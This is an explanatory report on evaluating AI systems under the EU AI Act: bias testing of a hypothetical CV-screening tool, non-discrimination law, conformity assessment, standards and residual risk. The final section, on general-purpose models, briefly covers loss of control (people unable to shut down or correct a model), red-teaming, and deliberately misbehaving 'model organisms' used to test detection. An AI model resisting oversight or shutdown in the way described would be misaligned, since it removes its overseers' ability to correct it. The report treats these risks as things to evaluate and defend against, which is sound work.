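To get such results, the firm has to know which group each applicant belongs to. Weerts and colleagues list the grounds on which EU law bans discrimination in employment: racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. Grazioso and colleagues point out that these include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. The firm can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs a special legal basis to compare ethnic groups or to single out applicants with a disability.

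The Act originally provided this legal basis in Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems only. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) had pointed out that the draft left all other providers without one. In July 2026 the European Union deleted Article 10(5) and moved the rule to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The legislators explained that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk tier, such as some tools that score applications for public permits. Article 4a allows these additional companies and authorities to look for bias but does not require them to.

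The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- The provider controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with confidentiality obligations can see the data.
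- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The firm can satisfy the first condition by explaining that invented CVs show how the tool reacts to a name but not how often it passes real applicants from each group. The ban on sharing is harder to satisfy. On a strict reading, an employer that has asked applicants about their ethnicity may use the answers to test the tool but may not pass them to the firm, so the firm would have to ask applicants directly. It should also keep the answers out of the text it sends to the rented model, and match them with the tool's decisions afterwards.

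Deletion conflicts with the firm's need to repeat the test whenever the model's developer releases a new version. If the firm deletes the group labels after correcting a bias, it cannot check whether the next version brings the bias back. It could set a retention period that covers several releases and argue that it has not finished correcting the bias, but the wording of Article 4a does not clearly support that argument.

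*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) examines recruitment scenarios under the old article, whose conditions were the same. A company that uses data on ethnic origin to correct a bias can reasonably assume that it complies if it meets all the conditions. If it then uses the data for anything else, it breaches both the Act and the GDPR. Article 4a already applies, so the CV firm can rely on it now to prepare for December 2027.

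### Results for the two groups

The table divides the firm's test results by group. The false-positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool passes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,500 | 500 |
| Suitable | 300 | 100 |
| Suitable, passed | 252 | 68 |
| Unsuitable, passed | 132 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants passed) | 25.6% | 19.2% |
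| Sensitivity | 84% | 68% |
| False-positive rate | 11% | 7% |
| Precision | 66% | 71% |

The tool is equally accurate for both groups, so a firm that compared only accuracy would report no bias. But in group B the tool wrongly rejects a larger share of applicants and wrongly passes a smaller share, and the two differences cancel out. Its sensitivity, the share of suitable applicants it passes, is lower in group B. If it were the same as in group A, the tool would pass 84 of group B's suitable applicants instead of 68. The gap looks larger as a rate of wrongful rejection, because the tool rejects 16% of suitable applicants in group A and twice that share, 32%, in group B.

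Precision, however, is higher in group B: an applicant from group B who passes is more likely to be suitable than one from group A. A firm could present this as the tool working better for group B, but it may also mean that the tool applies a stricter standard to group B and passes only its strongest applicants. The lower sensitivity and false-positive rate in group B fit this explanation.

The firm also has to consider whether the gaps could be due to chance. The sensitivity gap is 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 26 points. A gap of zero is therefore unlikely, but the true gap could be anywhere from moderate to very large. The gap in selection rates is 6.4 points, with an interval from about 2 to 10. Precision is 5 points higher for group B, but the interval runs from 15 points higher for group B to 5 points higher for group A, so there may be no real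 difference.

Most of the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from group B, which has only 100 suitable applicants. If it had 300 and the rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow, running from 9 to 23 points. Adding applications from group A would narrow it much less.

A tool can also meet a threshold overall but miss it for one group. This tool met the firm's 75% sensitivity threshold overall and for group A, but reached only 68% for group B. The firm should decide before the test whether the threshold applies to each group separately and how large a gap between groups it will accept. If it had allowed a gap of 5 points, the tool would clearly have failed. If it had allowed 10 points, the measured gap would still have been too large, but the true gap could be within the limit.

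Smaller groups are harder to test. Grazioso and colleagues describe "fairness gerrymandering", in which a system treats women and men alike, and Black and white people alike, but treats Black women much worse. Testing every combination of traits soon leaves too few people in each group for a reliable result. If the tool passed 14 of 20 suitable applicants in one subgroup, its sensitivity there would be 70%, with a confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. The firm could report this result as a reason to collect more data, but not as evidence of equal treatment.

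### Why the metrics conflict

Computer scientists have turned each of these comparisons into a formal definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, equal opportunity requires equal sensitivity, and predictive parity requires equal precision. Equalised odds requires both equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates. A system generally cannot satisfy all of these definitions when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable applicants.

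The reason is arithmetic. If *p* is the share of suitable applicants in a group, then:

false-positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision) / precision × *p* / (1 − *p*)

If two groups have the same sensitivity and the same precision but different values of *p*, their false-positive rates must differ. Suppose that 50 of the 500 applicants in group B (10%) were suitable, and that the tool passed 80% of suitable and 10% of unsuitable applicants in both groups. Its precision would be 67% in group A and 47% in group B, and its selection rates would be 24% in group A and 17% in group B. To raise group B's precision to 67% at the same sensitivity, the tool could pass only 20 of the 450 unsuitable applicants in that group. The false-positive rate would then be 10% in group A and 4.4% in group B.

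*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) demonstrates the conflict on a simulated population of 20,000 in two equal groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The score was calibrated, so the same score stood for the same probability in both groups, but the error rates still differed at every possible cut-off. According to *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), the metrics can agree only if the base rates are equal or the system predicts every outcome correctly.

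The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. As Grazioso and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica looked at defendants who did not reoffend, and found that the tool had given a higher-risk label to almost twice as large a share of the Black defendants as of the white ones. The company behind COMPAS answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well in both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups have different base rates of reoffending.

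The CV firm cannot blame its 16-point gap on the impossibility theorem, because the panel judged 20% of applicants suitable in both groups. With equal base rates, a tool with equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates would also have equal precision and equal selection rates. If the firm does cite the theorem, an assessor should ask for the base rates. Some of the firm's customers may receive applications with unequal base rates, however, and for them the firm has to decide which metric matters most.

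That choice depends on what the decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most in a screening test that leads to a second look, while equal false-positive rates may matter most in detention decisions, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. The CV tool is a screening test because a recruiter looks at the applicants who pass, so sensitivity should be the main metric for comparing groups as well. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false-positive rates to measure fairness at all.

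Adding more metrics does not remove the need to choose. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the earlier results on particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist, and shows limits to what passing one can certify.

### What non-discrimination law adds

EU non-discrimination law applied to recruitment long before the AI Act, and it covers the outcomes that Article 10 largely leaves out. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, whether or not anyone intended to, and the law allows it only in a few cases. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a police force that required applicants to be at least 1.70 metres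 tall, which excluded far more women than men. A CV tool whose results differ between groups would usually raise the question of indirect discrimination. It could count as direct discrimination if the tool relied on a feature inseparable from a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is from sex.

Statistics matter at the start of a case because they can help an applicant present enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the other side. Grazioso and colleagues note that the definition of indirect discrimination covers disadvantages that a rule would cause, so a provider can assess them before anyone has suffered harm.

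No fixed gap triggers the presumption. In the *Seymour-Smith* case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a requirement of two years' employment, and the EU's Court of Justice thought that this did not appear to show a considerably smaller percentage of women. The gap between the CV tool's selection rates is smaller in percentage points (6.4 against 8.5) but larger as a ratio, since group B passes at 75% of group A's rate, whereas women met the requirement at 89% of the men's rate. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) interprets the case law as concerned with relative risk, which favours the ratio. But Weerts and colleagues find that the Court has not used statistics consistently.

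The choice of metric also depends on which people a court would compare. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) explains that a court could consider everyone who applied for a job or only those who met its minimum requirements. Comparing all applicants means using the selection rate, while comparing qualified applicants means using something close to sensitivity. In the CV test, group B is behind by 6.4 points in selection rate and 16 points in sensitivity. The firm should report both metrics, because it cannot know which comparison a court would choose.

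A defendant can then try to justify the disadvantage, perhaps by pointing to the tool's accuracy. Weerts and colleagues warn that accuracy on past data is poor evidence if the labels are biased. They also identify one clear rule in the case law, which is that the defendant must use a less discriminatory means if it would achieve the same aim. The firm can test whether such a means exists. Suppose its scoring scheme deducts points for career breaks, which are more common in group B. The firm can remove the deduction and rerun the test on fresh applications. If the gap shrinks and overall performance holds up, neither the firm nor an employer could easily claim that the deduction was necessary.

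Changing the scoring scheme is safer than lowering the cut-off score for group B. A lower cut-off would be quicker, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* confirms that separate thresholds can produce equal error rates. But the tool would then use a protected characteristic to decide who passes, which is the usual form of direct discrimination. It would also need a record of each applicant's group in everyday use.

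### Should providers choose the metric?

Critics think the Act leaves providers too much freedom. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) calls its treatment of fairness ambiguous and warns that existing biases may persist without clear guidance. Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which a developer picks whichever metric makes a system look fair. The CV firm could do this by publishing only accuracy or precision. It has a commercial reason to do so, because a published gap in sensitivity could help a rejected applicant sue one of its customers. Meding also questions whether self-assessment protects people's rights, and notes that a provider may not know the setting in which a customer will use the system.

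The case for flexibility comes largely from scholars of non-discrimination law. Weerts and colleagues argue that a provider should consider whether a gap reinforces existing inequality in society instead of aiming for a precise threshold. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* reaches a similar conclusion from the case law, in which the relevant groups, the comparison and the evidence all depend on the facts of each case. A legal maximum of, say, 5 points could mislead, because a smaller gap might still be unlawful if the employer could easily have avoided it, and a larger one might have a good justification.

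This is a strong argument against a fixed permitted gap, but not for letting providers decide which results to disclose. The Act could require every provider of a recruitment tool to publish the number of suitable and unsuitable applicants in each group and how many of each the tool passed. Anyone could then calculate all the metrics in the table, and courts could still decide what they mean. New York City's Local Law 144 already regulates the measurement in more detail. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) says the law requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools by race, ethnicity and sex, including combinations such as Black women. EU case law gives providers less reason to test combinations, because in *Parris* the Court refused to recognise discrimination based on age and sexual orientation together when neither ground alone was enough.

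Under the 2026 amendment, national bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination will be able to obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. They can check a provider's choice of metric only if the documentation contains results by group.

A European standard may narrow the choice. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists a draft on managing bias, prEN 18283, dated November 2026. Internet Policy Review's *Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies can settle such matters, citing feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. prEN 18283 goes beyond a strict reading of Article 10 by covering bias in the system or model as well as in the data. But according to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the bias covered includes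 bias that is "unwanted" under the provider's and deployer's own specification of the system. Unless the final text also sets minimum requirements, a firm that never specified equal sensitivity as a goal might follow the standard without reporting the 16-point gap.

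## How conformity assessment judges the evidence

Before the CV firm can sell its tool under the high-risk rules, it must itself decide whether the test results are good enough. The Act calls this process conformity assessment, and for some other systems a notified body carries it out instead. In both cases the assessor works from the technical documentation, so a good test does little for the provider if the documentation describes it badly.

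### What the file must contain

Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation. The provider must write it before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date and store it for ten years. On testing, it must include:

- the validation and testing procedures, with the main characteristics of the data
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and an explanation of why the performance metrics suit this system
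- the test logs and all test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible
- the overall accuracy the provider expects, and the accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom deployers will use the system
- foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk, including discrimination
- the harmonised standards the provider applied or, where it applied none, the solutions it used to meet the requirements

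The Act does not define a test log or a test report, but the difference matters to an assessor. A useful log for the CV test would have 2,000 rows, each with the application's number, the versions of the tool and the rented model, the score, the decision and the panel's label. An assessor could recalculate every metric from those rows and the group labels, which the firm has to store separately and may have to delete. A report that contains only the firm's chosen metrics does not allow this.

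The dates help show whether the firm chose its thresholds before or after it saw the results, if it also dates the document that sets them. The word "all" means that a firm that ran the test five times and was satisfied only with the last result should file five reports, at least if the runs concerned the system it now sells. It is less clear whether the duty extends to early prototypes.

The annex's item on groups requires only "accuracy", which was the same for both groups in the CV test, so the firm could satisfy the wording without revealing the difference in sensitivity between them. The separate requirement for metrics of discriminatory impact is the better basis for demanding that the firm report sensitivity for each group.

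### From a legal requirement to a test

An assessor also needs to know which tests the file should contain, but the Act's articles rarely name any. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, a December 2025 paper by researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden, offers a method for deriving them. The researchers sort the Act's obligations under eleven headings: seven principles from the EU's earlier ethics guidelines for AI, plus quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record keeping. They then divide each heading into smaller requirements, look for an international standard, audit manual or scientific paper that explains how to check each one, and write down the check.

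The paper classifies every check as a control or a test. A control establishes that a procedure or safeguard exists, while a test measures what the system does. Each check also has a target, which is the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults, from which the paper derives a requirement for resilience and reliability. That requirement leads to three tests (stress testing, drift detection and deliberate fault injection) and one control (ensuring that backup components exist). The CV firm would still have to turn "stress testing" into a test it can run, such as a batch of scanned CVs with a minimum sensitivity. Neither the paper nor the Act specifies that minimum.

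The method is only as good as its final checks. Calibration is the only test the paper's table lists under accuracy and uncertainty. It checks whether the system's confidence scores match its results. If the CV tool gives each of 200 applicants an 80% chance of being suitable, about 160 of them should be suitable. This is useful, but a firm that tested only calibration would not learn how many suitable applicants fall below its cut-off. The researchers say their list is not exhaustive, so an assessor should use it to find missing topics, not as proof that a file is complete.

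Controls alone can't show whether human oversight, required by Article 14, works in practice. All seven checks in the paper's table are controls, such as confirming that a person can override the system. For the CV tool, the assessor would confirm that recruiters can move an applicant up the ranking, but not whether they ever do. To test this, the firm could place 20 strong applicants near the bottom of a trial ranking and count how many the recruiters move up.

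### Which route a system takes

Article 43 decides who judges the file. The text below follows the amended version in Osborne Clarke's edition.

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (including recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement) | The provider's internal control under Annex VI |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements | The provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
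| Annex III, point 1, in other cases | A notified body under Annex VII |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added |

The CV tool falls under point 4, so the firm uses internal control. It can use that route even if it ignores standards, because the condition about standards applies only to biometric systems. When standards are lacking, the provider of a face-recognition system must therefore go to an outside body, while the CV firm still assesses itself, but against vaguer criteria. If a biometric system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

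The 2026 amendment clarifies that manufacturers do not have to choose an outside assessment just because their product includes a high-risk AI system. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. A manufacturer may use that option only if it has also followed harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. When a notified body assesses the product, it now also assesses the manufacturer's quality management system for AI. A system that falls under both Annex I and Annex III follows the product route.

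### The two procedures compared

Under internal control, the provider carries out all three steps of the assessment itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which requires written procedures for matters such as design, testing and data management. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then verifies that its design and development process, and its plan for monitoring the AI system after sale, are consistent with the documentation.

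The notified-body route covers the same ground but gives an outsider the power to disbelieve the provider.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | The provider checks its own system | The body assesses it, then audits it periodically |
| Test data | No outsider has to see it before sale | The body gets full access where this is relevant and necessary |
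| Doubts about a test | The provider decides whether to test again | The body can demand more evidence or tests, and must run its own if the provider's do not satisfy it |
| The trained model | The provider uses whatever access it has | The body can get access, including to the parameters, after other means have failed |
| Outcome | The provider's declaration | A certificate or a refusal with reasons; after a certificate, the provider's declaration |
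| Later changes | The provider decides whether they require a new assessment | The provider reports planned changes and the body decides |

Both routes end with the provider signing an EU declaration of conformity and affixing the CE marking. Providers of most Annex III systems also register them in an EU database. The CE marking on the CV tool does not show an employer that an outsider has tested it.

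A notified body could have improved the CV evidence considerably by rerunning the tool on the 2,000 applications, asking why the panel rated some people unsuitable, and testing layouts the firm had not thought of. But the firm rents its language model and has never seen the parameters, so it could not have handed them over. A provider of a biometric system built on a rented model would have the same problem.

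Certificates last for up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five years for Annex I systems, and the body can renew them after a reassessment. The body must suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem in time. The Act sets no expiry date for the CV firm's own declaration.

### How many notified bodies there are

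The number of notified bodies limits how much outside assessment is possible. A body may issue certificates under the Act only after a national authority has assessed and designated it. One reason the European Union postponed the high-risk duties was that those authorities were slow to start. The Commission publishes the current list of notified bodies in its NANDO database. A provider should check there that a body's designation covers the AI Act and the type of system concerned, since many listed bodies are designated only for other product laws.

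Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can assess the AI in those products under their existing designation, if the authority has also checked that they meet certain requirements, including independence and technical competence. They must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin.

### What a harmonised standard gives a provider

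A provider that follows a harmonised standard can avoid much of the argument about whether its evidence is sufficient. Under Article 40, once the Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this presumption by showing that the system breaks the law. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not apply them must explain its own solutions in the technical documentation.

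Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint technical committee. The Commission asked them to do so on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. After they publish a standard, the Commission checks its content against the Act before submitting it for reference in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

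In October 2025, after the standards bodies had missed both deadlines, their technical boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission stressed the urgency of the overdue standards when the committee met in Copenhagen that November, and that the drafts were then at different stages of maturity. The first standard appeared in July 2026.

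| Subject | Article | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Unpublished as of July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 | Unpublished as of July 2026 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Draft dated November 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Unpublished as of July 2026 |
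| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Unpublished as of July 2026 |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The finished EN 18286 changes rather little for test evidence, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard that "changes everything". EN 18286 sets out how a company in any sector should organise its governance, documentation and control of the system over its lifecycle. The CV firm can use it to show that it has a proper procedure for testing, but not that a sensitivity of 80% is appropriate.

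The legal effect of EN 18286 is also uncertain. Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include those on risk, data and accuracy. Quality management is in Section 3. But the amended paragraph on the Commission's requests for standards mentions a presumption for both sections, so the legislators seem to have assumed a wider effect. On either reading, a biometric provider that follows only EN 18286 still has to use a notified body, because it has applied no harmonised standard for the Section 2 requirements.

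Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026, about three months before the reference appeared. If references to the other standards took as long to appear, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt those standards by early September 2027 for providers to benefit when the Annex III duties begin that December. The CV firm needs them earlier because it has to design its tests and collect data before it can run the tests.

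If the standards bodies deliver late, or their standards neglect fundamental rights, the Commission may write common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity. It can do so only if no reference to a suitable standard has been published and none is likely to be within a reasonable period. A provider that departs from common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so they are harder to depart from than standards.

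A few presumptions of compliance apply even without a standard on the Act's requirements. Article 42 presumes that a system complies with the rule on representative settings if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where it will be used. This nearly restates the rule, so it helps the CV firm little. The firm still has to prove that its 2,000 applications resemble the real ones. A recognised EU cybersecurity certificate is more useful because it creates a presumption of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements it covers.

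### The Ombudsman's inquiry

If a standard can settle what counts as sufficient evidence, it matters who writes it. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group said that the standards bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure balanced representation of interests.

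The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. She closed it on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record accompanying the European Commission's reply. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent.

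The request matters in practice to anyone who judges test evidence. Suppose the final accuracy standard tells providers how to document a threshold but sets no minimum for recruitment tools. Minutes could show whether the experts found a minimum technically unworkable or whether companies that sell such tools objected to it. Without minutes, a court or an applicant can read only the standard itself. In October 2026, the Commission proposed a wider reform of standard-setting. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) says the reform would make the system faster and give smaller companies more representation. Those companies may include the CV firm, but the people it screens are a separate interest group.

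### How much residual risk is acceptable

Even with a complete set of standards, the assessor would still have to make a judgement. Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". That requirement does not specify who judges or by what measure, but under internal control the provider makes the judgement.

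*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that, from the 2021 impact assessment to recent Commission guidelines, EU institutions have presented no specific method for calculating risk. Each part of the Act's definition of risk is open to interpretation.

Probability depends on which event the assessor has in mind. The CV tool wrongly rejected 32 of the 100 suitable applicants in group B, and the firm could describe the same result in several ways:

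- Of all 2,000 applicants, 1.6% were suitable members of group B whom the tool rejected.
- A suitable applicant from group B has a 32% chance of rejection.
- If ten suitable people from group B apply to an employer, there is a 98% chance that the tool rejects at least one of them, assuming that the errors are independent.

All three figures are correct, but 1.6% sounds acceptable and 98% does not. The 98% figure describes the risk from the perspective of a person the Act is meant to protect, so it is the best basis for a decision about fundamental rights, although Article 9 does not require the firm to use it.

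How to combine probability and severity is just as open. If a provider multiplies probability by a severity score, a harm with a score of 1 and a probability of 10% counts the same as a harm with a score of 100 and a probability of 0.1%. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would stop a provider from discounting a grave harm because of a low probability that it can barely estimate. This approach would help less with the CV tool, because it is unclear how serious it is to lose one chance of a job, and whether it is worse when the same tool rejects the same person at fifty employers.

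They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses a method of measurement that makes the risk look small. Their main concern is that a provider might do this to argue that its system is not high-risk, but the three figures above show that providers of high-risk systems face the same temptation. When a provider claims that a residual risk is acceptable, an assessor should therefore ask which event, group of people and severity scale the claim is based on, and whether the provider settled them before the test.

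### Does self-assessment prove anything?

Under internal control, the CV firm selects the data, metrics and thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. Critics can point out that a firm with a weak product has a strong incentive to make easy choices, and that nobody outside the firm has to examine the file before the first applicant is rejected.

Defenders reply that the firm has to expect market surveillance authorities to inspect its file later. These authorities can demand the documentation and test data, and can order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and giving authorities misleading information carries a separate fine. The dated and signed reports matter here because they identify who vouched for which result.

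Liability adds less than the reply suggests, at least in recruitment. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes it easier to prove a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules. But it compensates for injury, property damage and loss of data, and a wrongful rejection normally causes none of these. A patient harmed by a diagnostic system can use the directive, but a rejected job applicant has to rely mainly on discrimination law and usually sues the employer. Applicants also have to suspect something before they can sue, and those who never reach a shortlist rarely learn that software rejected them, let alone that a better tool would have passed them.

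Surveillance also works much better against invented results than against easy tests that are honestly reported. An authority with the log and the system can rerun a test and compare the results, which can deter a firm from inventing them. But if the firm had set its sensitivity threshold at 60% and explained why, the authority would have to argue, without a standard to support it, that 60% is not "appropriate" for recruitment. The objection to self-assessment is therefore strongest where the Act leaves most to judgement, and minimum requirements for each use would address it better than more inspections.

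Assessment by a notified body is also only a partial solution. The provider chooses and pays the body, and without a legal minimum to apply, the body has the same difficulty with the 60% threshold. The Act does allow the Commission to move any of the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to the notified-body route, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether the bodies have enough capacity.

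### When a change reopens the assessment

A conformity assessment covers the system as it was when the provider carried out the assessment. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the provider does not sell the modified system to anyone new. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose.

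The CV firm can work through the definition when the developer of its rented model releases a new version:

1. Does the intended purpose change? If the firm also starts to advertise the tool for ranking employees for promotion, it does, and the firm needs a new assessment unless it planned this extension in the first one.
2. Did the initial assessment plan for the change? The firm may have described how it would replace the model and which tests the new version would have to pass.
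3. If not, does the change affect compliance? The firm has to rerun its accuracy, robustness and bias tests to find out.

The third question is hard to answer because the Act does not define "affected". Suppose overall sensitivity rises from 80% to 82% with the new model, but falls from 68% to 61% in group B. The fall in group B is directly relevant to the risk of discrimination, so it is safer to treat the modification as substantial. A firm that checked only the overall threshold of 75% would conclude that compliance was unaffected. Whether a modification is substantial is less clear when a result drops but every result stays above its threshold.

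Planning changes in advance is the obvious way to avoid repeated assessments, and the Act supports it for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The CV tool does not learn, so the firm has to rely on the general words "foreseen or planned". The firm would have a respectable argument if its plan named the tests, the thresholds for each group and the conditions for going back to the old version. A statement that it may change the model from time to time would not be enough, because an assessor could not check anything against it.

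Customers can also trigger the rule. Under Article 25, a deployer or another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. An employer that replaces the firm's scoring scheme could therefore have to produce its own test evidence, and the figures in the firm's instructions would no longer describe the employer's tool.

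## Evaluating a general-purpose model for systemic risk

The developer of the language model inside the CV tool tests the model for the abilities that a large-scale attack would need, because it cannot let someone attempt such an attack to see whether the model helps. The firm that sells the CV tool, by contrast, can count the tool's errors on job applications.

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously, and the provider must document it. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act does not specify a protocol or a pass mark, so most providers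 turn to the Code of Practice for the details.

The Code is voluntary. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although CSET writes that following the Code also brings it. Until a suitable standard exists, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. This applies to Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

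The Commission can also obtain access to a model and evaluate it itself, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The maximum fine for model providers is the same as for providers of high-risk systems. So far the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, which summarises a Commission FAQ. The AI Office expects these discussions to intensify and expects to use its formal powers where they fail. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a paper that the AI Office and the Commission's research service published in February on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without an excessive burden.

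### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online edition from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, contains the procedure. A provider must complete it at least once before placing a model on the market. During development, the provider also runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, for example when training compute reaches a certain amount. Those tests do not have to meet the standards described below.

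Commitment 2 of the Code covers the identification of risks. The provider first makes an open search across the areas of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as public health and fundamental rights, and decides which of the risks it finds are systemic. It must then add four specified risks, whatever the search finds:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by helping people who previously lacked the skill.
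- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Discrimination is not one of the four, though the Code mentions it among the examples for the open search.

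The provider then writes scenarios for each risk. The Code specifies only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate", but the rest of the evaluation depends on these scenarios. A useful scenario specifies who is acting, what they want, what skills and money they have, and which steps the model would help with. Someone with an undergraduate science degree trying to produce a known pathogen needs different help from a well-funded laboratory trying to develop a new one. The provider has to test what the model adds for people with little training in the first scenario, and whether it can replace a rare specialist in the second. A test with students would reveal very little about the second.

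Commitment 3 covers the analysis of each risk. The provider gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident records, expert interviews and studies of competing products. It evaluates the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Under the Code, the estimate may be a number, a word such as "moderate" or a cell in a matrix. After release, the provider monitors the model to check whether the estimate still holds.

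### Choosing the methods

The Code leaves the choice of evaluation methods to the provider, as long as they suit the model and the risk. A set of questions with known answers takes the least effort, and a provider can repeat it for every new version. But it measures knowledge, and a person who knows the theory may still fail in a laboratory or on a real network. Task-based evaluations are closer to practice. In a cyber evaluation, for instance, the model may have to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden file. In red-teaming, experts work with the model or attack it without a fixed script, so they can follow up on surprises that a question set would miss. The Code requires some open-ended testing for this reason.

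Some methods use a substitute for the real hazard. When the material is secret or hazardous, testers can set a harmless task that needs the same skills. They can also build a "model organism", a model they deliberately train to behave badly, and check whether their tests detect the behaviour.

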